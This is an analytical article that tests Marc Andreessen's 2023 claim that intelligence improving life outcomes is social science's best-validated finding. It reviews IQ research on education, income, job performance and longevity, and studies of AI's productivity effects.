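# Marc Andreessen's claim that intelligence improving life outcomes is social science's "most validated" conclusion

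## What Andreessen wrote and how the argument is built

On 6 June 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words in defence of artificial intelligence. He began his case with the claim that social science has no better-supported conclusion than that intelligence improves people's lives. He argued that because AI can add to human intelligence, it can improve nearly everything that intelligence improves, and that the people who fear it have things backwards. The research he had in mind is extensive and mostly based on IQ tests. But those studies compared people by their test scores rather than by the software they had, so applying the findings to AI requires further steps.

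### The author and the occasion

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser. He later co-founded the browser company Netscape and then Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies. AI is core to many of the startups he invests in, Fortune reported on the day the essay came out (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He is open about this in the essay's last lines, where he promises that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can.

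In marginal notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds. Jacobs also complained that Andreessen is suspicious of critics paid by universities and think tanks but never applies the same suspicion to himself. That seems fair, though an investor's interest is only a reason to check a claim about social science and doesn't count as evidence against it.

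The essay appeared on a16z's website, and The Free Press also ran it, as *AI Will Save the World*. A few weeks later, Ben Thompson, who broadly agrees with Andreessen about AI, introduced Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* by counting it among Andreessen's three seminal essays, with "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) and "It's Time to Build". The essay came out a week after AI researchers and executives signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of it answers worries of that kind, but the claim about intelligence comes before any of the answers, as the reason to want AI.

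### The sentence and the list

Andreessen writes that the "most validated core conclusion of social science" is that "human intelligence makes a very broad range of life outcomes better". He refers to thousands of studies over many decades but names none of them. The copy of the essay that Jacobs annotated lists the web links on each page, and the page with this sentence has none. Andreessen did link to a ranking of killer-robot films shortly before the sentence, and to news stories about AI art and therapy chatbots shortly after it. He doesn't say in the passage what he means by intelligence or how anyone measured it.

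His next sentence lists eighteen outcomes that he says are better for smarter people. Three concern education: achievement in school, reading comprehension and learning new skills. Six concern work: job performance, occupational status, income, leadership, success as an entrepreneur and handling complex tasks. The other nine are financial decisions, health, longevity, creativity, the creative arts, settling conflicts, seeing other people's point of view, parenting and satisfaction with life.

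Andreessen's list mixes outcomes that overlap with intelligence by definition and outcomes that don't. Psychologists define intelligence partly as the ability to learn and to cope with complexity, so "learning new skills" and "managing complex tasks" nearly restate the definition. Reading comprehension is a common part of mental tests. It didn't take thousands of studies to connect these outcomes with intelligence. Longevity, parenting and life satisfaction do require evidence, because a person could reason brilliantly and still die young or be miserable, and only data can show how often that happens.

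Andreessen hedges a little, writing of "a very broad range" of outcomes and "almost every" domain. Later in June he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he and Fridman discussed the essay's main case for about eight minutes before turning to the dangers of AI. In October 2023 he repeated the claim in a written statement to the US Senate.

### What the research measures

Andreessen writes about intelligence, which most of the studies measure using IQ. An IQ test combines a person's results on reasoning, learning and problem-solving tasks into a single number. Testers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is 15. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. Someone with an IQ of 115 has scored higher than roughly five people in six.

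One number can stand for many tasks because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as vocabulary and pattern puzzles. Psychologists infer from this a common factor, which they call general intelligence, or *g*. In the first chapter of *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones describes IQ tests as a "rough, imperfect measure" of what an ordinary person would call general intelligence, and thinks mainstream psychology accepts that description. He limits the claim to reasonably healthy people in rich countries who have some prospect of an education. A single score also hides differences in ability. In *Why Two People with the Same IQ*, Stewart-Williams describes people with identical scores, one of whom is excellent with words while another processes information very fast but struggles with abstract thought.

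Researchers measure how closely IQ is related to something else, such as income, with a correlation, written *r*. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means that the two measures have no straight-line relationship. If the correlation between IQ and income were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, people one standard deviation above average in IQ would be, on average, 0.3 of a standard deviation above average in income. If both measures also followed a bell curve, the person with the higher IQ in a randomly chosen pair would have the higher income about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

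Researchers often square the correlation to get the "variance explained", the share of the differences in one measure that the other accounts for statistically. In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%. The other 91% reflects everything else, including luck and measurement error. All of these figures describe the same relationship, though some sound much more impressive than others. One measure can also "explain" another in this sense without causing it. Differences in shoe size "explain" a good share of the differences in reading ability among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and read better.

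A meta-analysis pools the results of many earlier studies. Pooling reduces chance errors, because they tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove an error that all the studies share. If people with high intelligence scores also tended to have richer parents, and no study allowed for that, pooling a thousand studies would give a precise but misleading estimate of intelligence's effect. So "thousands of studies" can make it nearly certain that intelligence and good outcomes go together without showing why.

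### The argument in five steps

Andreessen does not number his argument. Put in logical order, it runs like this:

1. Smarter people do better in almost every domain of life.
2. So intelligence causes better lives.
3. Intelligence also built civilisation.
4. AI augments human intelligence, meaning that it works as a tool that makes people's own thinking or work better.
5. So AI will improve all of these outcomes, for individuals and for the world.

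Each of the five is in the essay in some form. The inferences between them are mostly missing.

Andreessen never argues for the move from correlation to cause. He states the causal claim first, with the word "makes", and presents it as the finding itself. He then compares smarter people with everyone else as though he were only filling in the details. Intelligence researchers have put it more carefully. Scientific American's *IQ and Society* discusses a definition, published in the Wall Street Journal, whose framers wrote that IQ is "related" to many important educational, occupational, economic and social outcomes, probably more strongly than any other measurable human trait. The article accepts this as statistically true but rejects the idea that IQ itself causes the outcomes, because a score only summarises many mental processes that develop together and influence one another. This is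 right about the score, but it doesn't settle much about the abilities behind the score, which may well be causes.

In his separate claim about civilisation, Andreessen calls intelligence the lever people used to create science, medicine, energy, art and the rest, and he credits it with raising the standard of living about 10,000 times over in 4,000 years. This cannot be right as a figure for income per head, because a dollar a day in 2000 BC would have become more than 3.6 million dollars a year. The figure is closer to the growth of total world output, which includes the effect of population growth. His broad point still holds, and even Jacobs, who objects to most of the essay, accepts that living standards have risen enormously.

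Andreessen makes the last two steps in one sentence, writing that AI offers the "opportunity" to augment human intelligence and so make all of these outcomes much better, along with others such as new medicines and solutions to climate change. A few lines later he moves from describing an opportunity to making predictions. He writes that every child will have an AI tutor, and every adult an assistant who is also coach, mentor and therapist. Scientists, artists, engineers, doctors and leaders will have AI collaborators. He suspects that leaders' use of AI may matter most, since a leader's better decisions affect everyone the leader directs. He has kept to this view since, and in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), a conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he presented AI more as a universal aid to thinking than as a replacement technology.

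He gives no reason to think that help from a machine affects a person's life the way being smarter does. The studies behind the first step compared people by their own abilities, which they had with them all day at school, at work and at home. A person with an AI assistant has the same abilities as before plus access to a tool. The tool may help as much as being smarter would, or more, but that needs separate evidence, which research on IQ cannot provide.

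He also assumes that people will use added intelligence for good ends, which Jacobs criticizes more than once. Andreessen's list of what intelligence has built includes physics and chemistry but no weapons, and in his account AI augments only what is on the list. The clearest case is war, where Andreessen expects AI advisers to reduce deaths because commanders make terrible decisions under pressure and with poor information. Jacobs replies that states at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that better advice would help them do it. Neither offers data, but Jacobs has found a real gap in the argument, because people who are good at getting what they want benefit others only if they want the right things.

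### People, lives and societies

The argument also shifts between several meanings of "more intelligence". Suppose Ann has an IQ of 115, Ben has an IQ of 100, and Ann earns more. That is a difference between people, and Andreessen lists eighteen differences of this kind in his sentence about smarter people. Raising Ben's IQ to 115 would be a change within one person. Ann's higher pay does not show that Ben would then earn more, because she may also have had better schools, better health or better-connected parents.

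Even with a good answer about Ben, we would not know what happens when everybody gains 15 points. Some of the benefits would surely reach everyone. For example, a population that understands its doctors' instructions is probably healthier. Occupational status is less likely to rise for everyone, because the number of high-status jobs is limited.

The rise in living standards is a change in whole societies, and Jacobs notes beside the passage that most of it came in the past hundred years. People were intelligent for thousands of years before that without getting much richer. Intelligence may have been necessary for the rise, but something else must explain its timing, and the obvious candidates are accumulated knowledge, machines and institutions.

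In one way this helps Andreessen. Writing, arithmetic and printing let people do far more with the minds they already had, and AI may be the next such tool. That argument is reasonable, and possibly better than the one he leads with, but it rests on the history of tools, which is not the subject of the thousands of studies he appeals to.

Andreessen acknowledges that some of the benefits he promises do not depend on intelligence. He calls AI "humanizing" because it lets people without technical skill make art and gives people a sympathetic friend to talk to in hard times, and he says medical chatbots already show more empathy than doctors. He also makes a separate economic case, in which AI raises productivity, lower prices leave people with more to spend, and wages and employment rise. Whether these claims are true does not depend on whether IQ has the effects he lists.

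## What research finds about intelligence and life outcomes

Andreessen's argument starts from the claim that smarter people do better in almost every domain of life. Researchers have pooled data on tens of thousands of people and found a clear link between IQ and some of the eighteen outcomes he lists, such as education and occupational status. The link they found with life satisfaction is close to zero. For a few other outcomes, including parenting, there seems to be no large pooled study.

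### What psychologists agree on

The closest things to an official position are two statements that psychologists wrote after *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, set off a public fight over IQ. Linda Gottfredson drafted one of them, "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", and 52 researchers signed it. This is the Wall Street Journal statement that Scientific American discussed, and Gottfredson (1997) reprinted it in an academic journal. The signatories judged that IQ is probably a better predictor than other human traits. Andreessen's claim is much bigger, because it ranks one conclusion against everything else social scientists have concluded.

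The American Psychological Association also set up a task force of eleven psychologists, including defenders and critics of IQ testing. Its report, "Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns", by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, put the correlation between test scores and school grades at about 0.5. The task force also stressed that a person's intellectual performance varies with the occasion and the subject. Neither group doubted that the tests predict something important.

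### How much a correlation tells you

According to TeamDay's *Marc Andreessen*, a summary of a later conversation, Andreessen said that intelligence is "0.4 correlated to basically everything", which "still leaves 0.6 unexplained". The second figure is wrong because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 explains 16% and leaves 84% unexplained.

If IQ and an outcome both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4, we should expect someone with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, to be 0.4 standard deviations above average in the outcome, or at about the 66th percentile. If we pick two people at random, the one with the higher IQ does better about 63% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, IQ explains 4% of the variance, the expected position falls to the 58th percentile, and the person with the higher IQ does better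 about 56% of the time. Odds like these could still help an employer choosing among thousands of applicants, but they are not much use for predicting how one person's life will go.

The correlations also differ a lot between outcomes. The sociologist Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, collected the largest available meta-analyses for 35 kinds of success and failure. The table gives some of his correlations, with the other columns calculated as above.

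| Outcome | Correlation with IQ | Variance explained | Expected percentile at IQ 115 | Smarter of two people does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education completed | 0.56 | 31% | 71st | 69% |
| Occupational status | 0.43 | 18% | 67th | 64% |
| Productivity of the group one leads | 0.33 | 11% | 63rd | 61% |
| Income | 0.20 | 4% | 58th | 56% |
| Creativity | 0.17 | 3% | 57th | 55% |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 0.5% | 53rd | 52% |
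| Happiness | 0.05 | 0.3% | 52nd | 52% |

### School, status and money

The evidence for Andreessen's claim is strongest for education and occupation. Strenze's figures for these come from his 2007 meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time, which covered about 85,000 people for education and 72,000 for occupation. For comparison, he cites a review that found an average correlation of 0.21 across meta-analyses in social psychology. The correlation between IQ and education is more than twice that.

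The correlation between intelligence and academic performance falls from 0.58 in primary school to 0.24 in secondary school and 0.23 at university. Part of the drop probably comes from range restriction, which weakens a correlation when researchers see only part of the population. Most students who reach university have already done well at school, so their scores are closer together and differences in IQ can explain less of the variation in their performance.

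How well people learn skills in work training correlates 0.38 with IQ. Even though learning new skills is close to what IQ tests measure, the scores leave most of the differences in learning unexplained.

Income is harder to predict. Strenze found a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and income in samples of the general population, and another meta-analysis found 0.27 in samples drawn more from particular employers and occupations. The economist Jay Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans over 25 years, and a Macmillan textbook gives the correlation he found between test scores and later income as 0.30. In the same 2007 paper, Zagorsky found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth once he allowed for other differences between people. This casts doubt on the inclusion of "financial decisions" in Andreessen's list, because if smarter people handled money much better, they should end up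 wealthier than others on similar pay.

### Health and length of life

Much of the good evidence on longevity comes from Scotland. On 4 June 1947, teachers there gave a 45-minute reasoning test to about 94% of the schoolchildren born in 1936. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) traced 65,765 of them up to 2015, by which time 25,979 had died.

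For each extra 15 IQ points at age 11, the risk of dying from respiratory disease was 28% lower at any given age. It was 25% lower for coronary heart disease, 24% for stroke, 19% for injury and 16% for dementia. Deaths from cancers unrelated to smoking barely varied with the scores. In the same birth cohort, *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) found a 20% lower risk of death from all causes per 15 points. The pattern is not unique to Scotland, since *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* cites a pooled estimate of 24% from 16 studies.

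Having richer parents doesn't explain most of these links. When Calvin and colleagues adjusted for childhood circumstances such as the father's occupation and overcrowding at home, the links shrank by only 10 to 26%. In another Scottish sample, adjusting for smoking and adult social position shrank them by 16 to 58%. This suggests that much of the benefit depends on how people live, but it doesn't make the link spurious, because smoking and social position may be part of how intelligence affects health.

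### The dispute over job performance

For decades the standard figure for the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter cited more than 6,500 times. Researchers usually compare workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings, find a much lower correlation, and then correct it upwards. They correct for noise in the ratings, which is fairly uncontroversial, and for range restriction, which is more disputed.

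If a firm hires the top half of its applicants by test score, the spread of scores among the people it hires is only 60% of the spread among applicants, so a researcher who studies the workers should raise the correlation by about two thirds. Now suppose the firm hires by interview instead and gives the workers the test years later. If interview results correlate 0.5 with test scores, the spread among the workers is still at least 90% of the spread among applicants, unless the firm was extremely choosy, so the researcher needs only a small correction.

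*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that earlier meta-analyses had often applied the large correction to both kinds of study. Yet about 80% of the studies had tested existing staff, most of whom had probably got their jobs some other way. With more cautious corrections, the estimate fell from 0.51 to 0.31. In the paper's new ranking, structured interviews predict performance better than ability tests do, at 0.42. Sackett and his co-authors admitted that they had used the old method themselves and taught it to their students. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports that one of the journal's reviewers asked why they hadn't published the point 40 years earlier.

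Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) made the most forceful reply in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. They objected that Sackett's team had assumed that range restriction, the bunching together of scores, was small among existing staff, when Hunter had measured it. Hunter used data from the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests used by the US Employment Service. Scores among existing staff can bunch together for many reasons, including that firms dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones out of the job. Ones and Viswesvaran recommend corrected correlations of 0.74 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.39 for unskilled ones, compared with raw correlations of 0.32 and 0.13. The corrections more than double the correlations, but even the raw figures show that IQ matters more in complex work, as Andreessen says.

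In *A reply to commentaries*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues pointed out that Hunter had no data on applicants. He estimated the spread of applicants' scores by pooling workers from many jobs, and his estimate was about 50% wider than the spread within each job. Sackett's team did the same with newer studies from the same programme, covering about 38,000 people, with a modest adjustment because applicants for one job vary less than workers in general. Their estimate was only 6% wider. It is hard to see how Hunter's large correction can be right for both sets of studies.

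The correlation is even lower in newer data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, attributed some of the past overcorrection to researchers using national norms when they needed the spread of scores among recent local applicants. Sackett's critics still disagree, and several of them co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

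A supervisor's rating of a worker reflects likeability and effort as well as skill. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites US Army research in which general mental ability correlated only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 with tested soldiering proficiency, after correction for range restriction. So 0.51 looks too high for the average correlation between IQ and supervisors' ratings, and something between 0.2 and 0.3 looks more likely. The correlation between IQ and the ability to do the job's tasks may be a good deal stronger.

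### Leadership, creativity and happiness

Intelligence correlates modestly with success in leadership, and the strength of the correlation depends on how success is measured. Strenze cites a 2004 meta-analysis by Timothy Judge and colleagues, who found that intelligence had a correlation of 0.33 with the productivity of the leader's group, 0.25 with becoming a leader, and 0.17 with how peers rated the leader.

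Intelligence correlates with creativity at 0.17, more weakly than with income. Its correlation with happiness, the closest measure to life satisfaction in Strenze's collection, is 0.05, based on 19 studies with about 2,500 people. That is so small that if you guessed which of two people was happier from their IQs, you would barely do better than chance.

The closest evidence on whether intelligence helps people settle conflicts comes from five negotiation studies with 862 people in total, which found a correlation of 0.07. This evidence is indirect, because negotiating a good price is a different skill from ending a quarrel. Strenze's collection has nothing on entrepreneurship, the creative arts, seeing other people's point of view or parenting, and he says that researchers had never pooled the evidence on several important forms of success. Andreessen therefore can't call the idea that smarter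 people are better parents one of the best-validated conclusions in social science, though it may well be true.

The collection also includes a few correlations between higher IQ and worse outcomes. Anorexia correlates 0.20 with IQ, the same as income does, though the anorexia figure comes from only 484 people.

### Whether the benefits level off

A correlation describes a straight-line trend, but some researchers suspect that the relationship between intelligence and success levels off or reverses at the top. John Antonakis and colleagues reported in 2017 that managers' ratings for effective leadership behaviour rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared Swedish men's pay with their scores on the test they took for military service. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored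 slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

However, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) looked at more than 48,000 people in four American and British studies and found no point at which more ability stopped helping. Similarly, Čukić and colleagues found in the Scottish data that the risk of death kept falling as scores rose, across the whole range.

The Swedish result is compatible with Brown's because the two teams asked different questions. Keuschnigg's team examined how clever people are at each level of pay, while Brown's team examined how well people do at each level of ability. Very high pay may depend mostly on luck, family or choice of industry, in which case the best-paid people won't be much cleverer than the merely well paid. An extra ten IQ points could still raise a person's expected income. The Swedish study is a good reason not to infer genius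 from a huge salary, but a weaker reason to think that high intelligence stops raising income.

### Personality, parents and other rivals

Intelligence predicts life outcomes well compared with other factors, but it isn't always the best predictor. In Strenze's comparison, parents' income correlates 0.20 with a person's own income, the same as IQ does in the general population. The father's occupation correlates 0.19 and education 0.29. The correlations for personality are lower, at 0.10 for extraversion and 0.07 for conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and hard-working. For job performance, Sackett's team put the correlation for conscientiousness at 0.21, not far below that for ability.

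The relative importance of intelligence and family background can change over a career. Ganzach (2011), in *A dynamic analysis of the effects of intelligence and socioeconomic background*, followed the wages of Americans with 12 years of schooling. Family background affected their starting pay, while intelligence mainly affected how fast their pay rose afterwards. *Student characteristics and behaviors at age 12 predict occupational success* (2015) found that traits such as being a responsible student predicted career success 40 years later, even after accounting for IQ and parents' status.

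A single intelligence score also doesn't capture every ability that matters at work. *More than general intelligence* found that occupations differed most in general intelligence, but among men they differed about 80% as much in technical ability.

### What critics say about the tests

Some critics doubt that IQ scores measure only intelligence. In *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011), observers watched videos of 251 boys taking IQ tests and rated how hard they were trying. After the researchers adjusted for effort, the scores predicted later outcomes less well, especially outside school. Effort is a plausible confounder because a boy who doesn't try hard on a test may not try hard at a job either. But Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac (2022) found that effort made only a small difference to adults' scores, so it probably explains at most part of the link between scores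 and outcomes.

Richardson and Norgate (2015) argue in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* that psychologists have no agreed theory of what goes on in the mind during a test, so they defend the tests by pointing to correlations with outcomes such as job performance. If those correlations depend on poor-quality supervisor ratings and large statistical corrections, the defence is weak. The later reduction in the estimated correlation with job performance, from 0.51 to 0.31, supports their concern about the corrections. Their criticism applies much less to the links with education or death, which don't depend on supervisors' ratings.

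The oldest objection to intelligence tests is that they are culturally biased. Gottfredson's signatories replied that the tests are not biased against native-born, English-speaking Americans of any race or class, because a given score predicts equally well for all of them. Equal prediction is a reasonable test of whether scores mislead an employer or a college, but it doesn't show that everyone had the same chance to develop the abilities. In an unfair society, a test can predict accurately partly because its scores reflect the unfairness. *A Critical Review of the Use of Cognitive Ability Testing for Selection* (Woods and Patterson, 2024) notes that people from ethnic minorities and low-income families still face disadvantage in selection for many professions.

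### Is it the "most validated" conclusion?

To show that one conclusion is the most validated in social science, someone would have to compare it with other well-supported conclusions. Economists have extensive evidence that people usually buy less of something when its price rises, and sociologists have extensive evidence that children of richer parents tend to end up richer. A fair ranking would need a common scale for findings like these, and a decision about whether to favor the number of studies, the size of the effect or the quality of the methods. Andreessen offers no such comparison, and neither consensus statement contains one.

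Some specialists come close to Andreessen's view. In *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, Lubinski (2025) regards the measurement of abilities as the most effective field in behavioural science. But specialists disagree on this point. The 703 organisational psychologists surveyed in *Controversy and consensus regarding the use of cognitive ability testing in organizations* agreed that ability tests are valid and fair, and that they are good but incomplete measures. They disagreed most about whether cognitive ability has a unique status.

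There is a strong case for calling the link with intelligence "well validated" for education, occupational status and longevity, where the samples are huge and the results have held up for decades. About eleven of the eighteen outcomes on the list have decent evidence of a link. That count includes creativity, where the link is weak, and three outcomes that nearly restate what intelligence tests measure. For the other seven, including parenting, settling conflicts and life satisfaction, the evidence is thin, indirect or close to zero.

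## Whether help from AI works like being more intelligent

The link between IQ and education, status or a long life supports Andreessen's case for AI only if intelligence causes these outcomes and using an AI affects a person's life in roughly the way a higher IQ does. The evidence that intelligence is a cause is fairly good for education and work. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether using an AI has a similar effect, and their results are mixed.

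### Does intelligence cause better outcomes?

IQ and income could rise together simply because rich parents pay for good schools and later find their children jobs. Genes could create a similar link between intelligence and lifespan. If some genes build healthier bodies, including brains, intelligent people will tend to live longer even if their intelligence does nothing to protect them.

Comparing siblings removes much of the first problem, because they grew up with the same parents. Siblings still differ by about 12 IQ points on average, compared with 17 for two strangers, which leaves enough variation to study. In 1995 Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship compared siblings using the American survey data behind *The Bell Curve*. They found little sign that family background had inflated the book's estimates of IQ's effect on adult success. They also found that the book had measured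 family background badly, and that background as a whole mattered at least as much as IQ.

Siblings share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so comparing them doesn't rule out a genetic explanation. In 2016 Rosalind Arden and colleagues combined twin studies from three countries and found a correlation of 0.12 between intelligence and length of life, about 95% of which they traced to genes. These genes may make people more intelligent, which then helps them live longer, or they may make the whole body sturdier, in which case raising people's intelligence wouldn't lengthen their lives.

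Schooling offers a better test, because governments have changed how much of it people get. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people to estimate how much an extra year of education raises IQ. The estimate was 1.2 points in studies that adjusted for earlier test scores, 2.1 in studies of laws that kept pupils in school longer, and 5.2 in studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The studies of laws are probably the best guide to lasting effects, since the pupils didn't choose to stay on and researchers mostly tested them as adults.

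It is harder to show that the extra points improve people's lives, because schools also award qualifications and teach useful subjects. Damon Clark and Heather Royer studied two British laws that raised the school leaving age and found no clear fall in deaths. This is weak evidence against Andreessen. In the Scottish data, a 15-point higher IQ was associated with a 20% lower risk of death, so two extra points should lower the risk by only about 3%, which is easy to miss.

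Studies of childhood lead exposure, which lowers intelligence, test the same idea in reverse. In 2017 Aaron Reuben and colleagues reported on 565 New Zealanders who grew up when leaded petrol exposed rich and poor families alike. For every extra 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood at age 11, IQ at age 38 was 1.6 points lower, after adjusting for childhood IQ, the mother's IQ and the family's social position. Children with more lead in their blood also ended up in lower-status jobs, and their loss of IQ accounted for about 40% of their downward mobility.

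Lead harms more than intelligence. Hans Grönqvist and colleagues followed 800,000 Swedish children through the phase-out of leaded petrol, and traced a sizeable share of lead's effects on crime and education to traits other than cognitive ability. So intelligence probably does cause some of the educational and career success associated with it, though less than the raw correlations suggest. Whether it also causes people to live longer is still an open question.

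### If everyone gained 15 points

Suppose Ann, with an IQ of 115, and Ben, with an IQ of 100, apply for the same manager's job, which goes to whoever scores higher. Ben gets the job if he alone gains 20 points, but Ann still gets it if both gain 15. The job is a positional outcome, one that depends on a person's rank among others. But any gain in Ben's health doesn't depend on Ann's score. Both may also do better work, which benefits the firm's customers whoever becomes manager.

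Occupational status is the most clearly positional outcome on Andreessen's list, meaning that it depends on how people rank against each other. Leadership is largely positional too, since leaders need followers. Performance on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect, and test publishers kept resetting the average to 100. Throughout that rise, only a tenth of workers could hold the top tenth of jobs.

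Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that studies of individuals understate the benefits of intelligence, because most of the benefits go to other people. An extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher pay. In 2010 Jones and Joel Schneider calculated that if each point raised income by only that much, differences in average IQ would explain about a sixth of the income inequality between countries. Jones thinks the full effect is much larger, because smarter populations save more, cooperate more and choose better policies. In an earlier study he collected experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players get the best joint result by cooperating but each can gain by cheating. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their college's average SAT score.

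If Jones is right, raising everyone's intelligence would be worth far more than the correlations for individuals imply, which would greatly strengthen Andreessen's argument. But much of the data on national IQ is poor. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who published the best-known collection in 2002, had test results for 81 countries and estimated the averages for 104 others from those of neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish institution for the developmentally disabled. Lynn put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies in 2010 and got about 82.

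International school tests use better samples than Lynn's, and countries that do well on them also tend to be richer, so Jones's case doesn't depend only on Lynn's data. But rich countries can afford better food and schools, and better samples don't show whether the high scores or the wealth came first. Jones's argument also doesn't establish Andreessen's, because an AI assistant would have to make people more patient and cooperative to produce these spillovers, and giving them better answers may not do that.

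### The 10,000-fold rise in living standards

Economic historians' estimates of the rise in income per person are far smaller than the 10,000-fold rise in the a16z essay. Brad DeLong put average income at roughly $110 a year in 2000 BC and $6,500 in AD 2000, both in 1990 dollars, a 60-fold rise. Angus Maddison, who assumed higher ancient incomes, estimated about a 13-fold rise since the year 1. DeLong's estimates of total world output rise about 14,000-fold, which is much closer to the essay's figure.

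In his defence, income is a crude measure over such a long period, since nobody in the ancient world could buy antibiotics at any price. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that a Babylonian had to work more than 40 hours to buy as much light as an American in 1992 could buy with less than half a second's work. By that measure Andreessen's figure is too low. But people spend much more on food and housing than on light, and those haven't improved nearly as much.

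Economists also disagree about what caused the rise. Robert Allen points to Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour. Joel Mokyr emphasises a culture in which scholars and craftsmen shared useful knowledge, while Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors emphasise institutions that protected property and restrained rulers. None of these explanations depends on people having become more intelligent around 1800. Psychologists have measured a rise in test scores, but it came later, and the better schools and food that growth paid for may well have caused it.

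### Better work with the tool

Nielsen's *Time to Build* (2026), a summary of one of Andreessen's podcast appearances, reports that he puts current AI models at an IQ of 130 to 140 and expects them to pass 200 and then 300. A person who uses one of these models doesn't acquire its IQ, just as someone who hires a brilliant accountant gets a better tax return without getting any better at arithmetic. Help of this kind is less useful for the many small judgements that people make without consulting anyone, such as how fast to drive or whether a pain is worth worrying about.

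A higher IQ would improve people's work both with a tool and without it. Researchers have measured AI's effects on each separately, and the results are better for work done with AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies. Agents with the AI resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained most, while the best got slightly faster but their quality slipped a little. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments with 4,867 software developers. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error is wide, and the less experienced developers again gained more.

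In Kenya, however, Nicholas Otis and colleagues found no clear effect on average when they gave a random half of 640 small-business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a familiar complaint, but a business owner has to judge whether the advice suits the business, and people differ a lot in how well they do that.

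On The Jordan Harbinger Show in 2023, Andreessen set out both the argument that the smartest people would pull ahead with AI and the argument that it would give less skilled people a "superpower". By January 2026, he was saying on Lenny's Podcast that AI makes good people very good and great people "spectacularly great", and that his best programmer friends had become ten times as productive.

Programmers seem to be writing far more code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Using all three generations of tools, up to agents that work on their own, raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of software releases by 30%. In four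 large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

The developers weren't randomly assigned, so some of the increase may reflect people adopting AI just as they got busier. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on past activity and running the same test on coding tools without AI. They think the gains shrink because people still have to review code, fix it and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which means extra AI code is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. Using such a tool differs from having a higher IQ, because a cleverer programmer would probably review code and choose projects better too, while a tool may speed up one stage and leave more work waiting at the next.

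In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists reported a similar queue, with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need to check AI output. They estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. Google, which sells AI, helped run the study. AI helps less with lab experiments, as Hall noted in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

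The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations about AI chatbots and linked their answers to official records. Users saved 2.8% of their working time, or about 13 minutes a day, according to Fisher's *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?* (2025). The researchers found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than a percent or two. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't cover the agents that transformed coding. Still, the results give reason not to assume that every productivity gain raises wages.

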